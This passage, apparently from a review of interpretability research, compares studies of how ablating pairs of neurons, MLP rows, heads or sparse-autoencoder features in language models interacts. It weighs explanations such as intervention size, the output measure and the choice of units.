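Erramilli found no need for pair terms on a response measure in Qwen-2.5-7B. An additive model with scale corrections predicted the effects of held-out interventions on new prompts with an R² of 0.983. Adding all 28 pair terms left the R² at about 0.983 and raised the average error by 0.3%. The 95% interval for the change in error ran from a 3.6% increase to a 5.7% decrease, so a modest benefit remains possible.

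Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, measured interactions between pairs of single MLP neurons. Their output measure was the gap between the average logits of two groups of possible first words. For each pair, they divided the size of the interaction by the size of the joint effect. In Qwen3-4B, this ratio averaged 0.020 for neurons in the same layer and 0.026 for neurons in different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.064 and 0.259. In two other models, most neurons had effects too small to measure reliably, so those ratios mainly reflect noise.

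The Qwen3-4B figures include only pairs in which at least one neuron had a large effect, which can make an interaction look negligible. For example, if removing two neurons separately has effects of 1.00 and 0.01, and removing both has an effect of 1.03, the interaction is only about 2% of the joint effect but twice the smaller individual effect. An additive model would predict the joint effect well but underestimate the effect of removing the weaker neuron after the stronger one is gone.

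Liu and colleagues also tested whether pair interactions could correct their single-neuron predictions. They measured 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, then added up the interactions for each prompt. The totals correlated with the shortfall in the single-neuron predictions at 0.20 in Llama and 0.18 in Qwen. They concluded that the interactions were noisy and didn't add up to a coherent correction.

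This is weak evidence that pairs don't matter, because with only 16 prompts, correlations of this size are consistent with true values from about −0.3 to 0.6. Positive and negative interactions can also cancel when they are added up. Fitting a separate coefficient to each pair and testing it on held-out removals would show whether individual interactions are predictable.

### Large interactions between individually weak parts

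*Structure is not mechanism* reports a much stronger interaction in DNABERT-2, a transformer that fills in hidden parts of DNA sequences. The study removed rows of MLP weights, each of which controls what an MLP layer writes to one number in the residual stream. Removing two of these rows separately increased the loss by 0.0218 and 0.0064. Removing them together increased it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum of the separate increases.

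To check whether this pair was an isolated case, the researchers applied Erramilli's procedure to ten rows with unusually high activations. They fitted the models to 78 subsets, used another 20 to choose the fitting settings, and tested the predictions on 20 more.

| Model | R² with rows at half strength | R² with rows removed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, fitted to subsets | 0.517 | 0.581 |
| With pair terms | 0.888 | 0.790 |

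The pair model had a lower average error in all 100 alternative divisions of the data. The largest of its 45 pair coefficients was for the two rows from the direct experiment, although the fit hadn't included a run that removed only those two rows. This is good evidence for the interaction in DNABERT-2. With the rows fully removed, about a fifth of the held-out variance remained unexplained, perhaps because some interactions involved more than two rows.

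The combined effect of the two rows can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects, even though they belong to the same layer, because later layers respond nonlinearly to their combined output. Liu and colleagues argue that the effects of neurons in one layer must add up exactly, because removing one doesn't change the input or the activation of another. The same reasoning would apply to these rows, but it doesn't account for the nonlinear response of later layers.

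The same study found interactions of both signs in a single layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a language model. Removing row 161 increased the loss by 287.2%, and removing row 749 increased it by 2.2%. Removing both increased it by only 2.1%, so removing row 749 prevented almost all the damage from removing row 161. The researchers repeated the experiment with a separate implementation, because a programming error could easily produce such a result, and got identical values. They don't know what causes the effect. In the same layer, removing rows 227 and 749 together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

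In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) found more moderate interactions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Khemais searched for important heads and MLP layers on the name task, separately for each of five pairs of names. For the three name pairs where the search selected both kinds of component, Khemais set one head and one MLP layer to zero, first separately and then together. The interactions were 6.6%, 12.4% and 32.7% of the combined size of the separate effects. Each figure comes from one pair of components and one pair of names, so the range is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

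A larger experiment in the same study used five four-layer transformers trained on an artificial lookup task. Across 1,440 measurements of removing parts of components in at least two layers, the joint effect typically differed by 0.59 logits from the sum of the layers' separate total effects, but by only 0.30 from the sum of the components' direct effects. This is probably because a total effect includes the response of later layers, and removing components there as well eliminates some of that response. Direct effects may therefore be the better starting point for predicting the effect of a joint removal, at least in models this small.

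### Combining learned features

Interactions also matter for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's activations as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often steer a model by adding or subtracting one feature's direction.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, subtracted three features from Qwen3-1.7B. They chose features that are more active when the model answers open-ended questions about its interests than when it gives practical instructions. Subtracting any one of them left a soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they subtracted all three at the same strength, the recipe and tyre instructions kept their sentence structure but had placeholders instead of content, and the engine explanation repeated itself.

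Part of this difference could come from the size of the change, because subtracting all three features moved the activations 1.91 times as far as subtracting one, so the researchers compared the joint intervention with random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. A strict test for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 completions after the joint intervention and 6 of 2,400 after the random ones. The specific combination of directions therefore matters, although the random directions also made the text less varied.

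Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for writing coherent content. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it subtracted a fixed amount whether or not the features were active. Subtracting an inactive feature can push the model into an unnatural state instead of removing something it was using. Comparing one feature with three also doesn't distinguish interactions between pairs from interactions among all three.

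Ma and colleagues avoided the problem of inactive features by removing only what active features contributed. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position, removed 384 random subsets of them, and used 128 of those subsets to test the predictions. They studied six behaviours in each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The additive model was already accurate, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual outputs. Adding pair terms raised the average to 0.996. Pair terms improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, and they helped more than the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms. In a harder test, which combined steering directions on multiple-choice questions, pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

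In the main experiment, the held-out subsets came from the same prompts as the subsets used for fitting, so the results show that pair terms describe what happens on a given prompt. They don't show that an interaction measured on one prompt carries over to another. Fitting each prompt separately also takes hundreds of runs.

### What could explain the different results

The table compares the direct measurements. For GPT-2, DNABERT-2, SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5, the last column gives the size of the interaction divided by the combined size of the separate effects. For the neuron pairs, it gives the published ratio of the interaction to the joint effect.

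| Study | Model | What was removed | Output measure | Relative interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistic Tomography* | GPT-2 small | Name movers and negative name movers | Logit difference | 0.71 |
| *Structure is not mechanism* | DNABERT-2 | Two MLP rows | Loss | 71 |
| *Structure is not mechanism* | SmolLM2-1.7B | Pairs of MLP rows | Loss | 0.10 to 0.99 |
| Khemais | Qwen2.5-1.5B | A head and an MLP layer | Logit difference | 0.07 to 0.33 |
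| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Two neurons | Gap between groups of logits | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Two neurons | Gap between groups of logits | 0.06 to 0.26 |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B had larger relative interactions than the smaller Qwen3-4B, and the two experiments on 1.5- to 1.7-billion-parameter models gave very different values.

The size of the intervention is a more likely explanation. A single neuron usually changes the residual stream much less than a whole MLP layer or a group of heads does, so later layers are less likely to respond nonlinearly. DNABERT-2 provides direct evidence, since halving the change to both of its rows reduced their interaction from 2.01 to 0.05. Constant curvature alone would have reduced it only to a quarter, about 0.50. The interaction therefore grows abruptly between half and full removal and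 would be hard to predict from small interventions. Ma and colleagues also found that removing only half of each feature's contribution made the additive model more accurate in eight of nine settings.

The output measure could also explain some of the difference, because effects that add up exactly in logits can interact in loss or probability. If the correct one of two answers leads by 10 logits, and two components each contribute 5 of those, removing either component raises the loss by less than 0.01, but removing both raises it by 0.69. The DNABERT-2 experiment measured loss, so part of the interaction it found may come from using that measure. Measuring the same two rows in logits would show how much of it does.

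None of these samples indicates how common interactions are among ordinary components, because researchers chose the components for particular properties. The DNABERT-2 rows were selected for extreme activations, and the groups in GPT-2 were already known to affect each other. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by how directly they raise or lower the measured output, and direct contributions tend to be additive.

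Whether pair terms are needed can depend on the choice of units. Erramilli showed this by using two sets of units to describe the same computation, a Tracr program that detects the letter A followed by B. If the units include a variable that is active when "AB" occurs, an additive model predicts the output perfectly. If they include only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive model explains about half the variance, and adding the product of these two variables restores perfect prediction.

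Ma and colleagues found a similar dependence in trained models. They randomly rotated the 16 feature directions while keeping their span and sum the same. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive model left a median of 2.2% of the variance unexplained with the original features and 12.0% with the rotated directions. The original features did better in all 18 settings. Finding better units may therefore reduce the number of interactions that researchers need to measure.

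All six studies date from 2026 and have one to three authors, and most of their results come from a single experiment on each model. The researchers who studied DNABERT-2 and SmolLM2 describe those interactions as proof that such cases exist, not as estimates of how common they are. The interactions in the name task have the strongest support because several groups have measured them with different methods.
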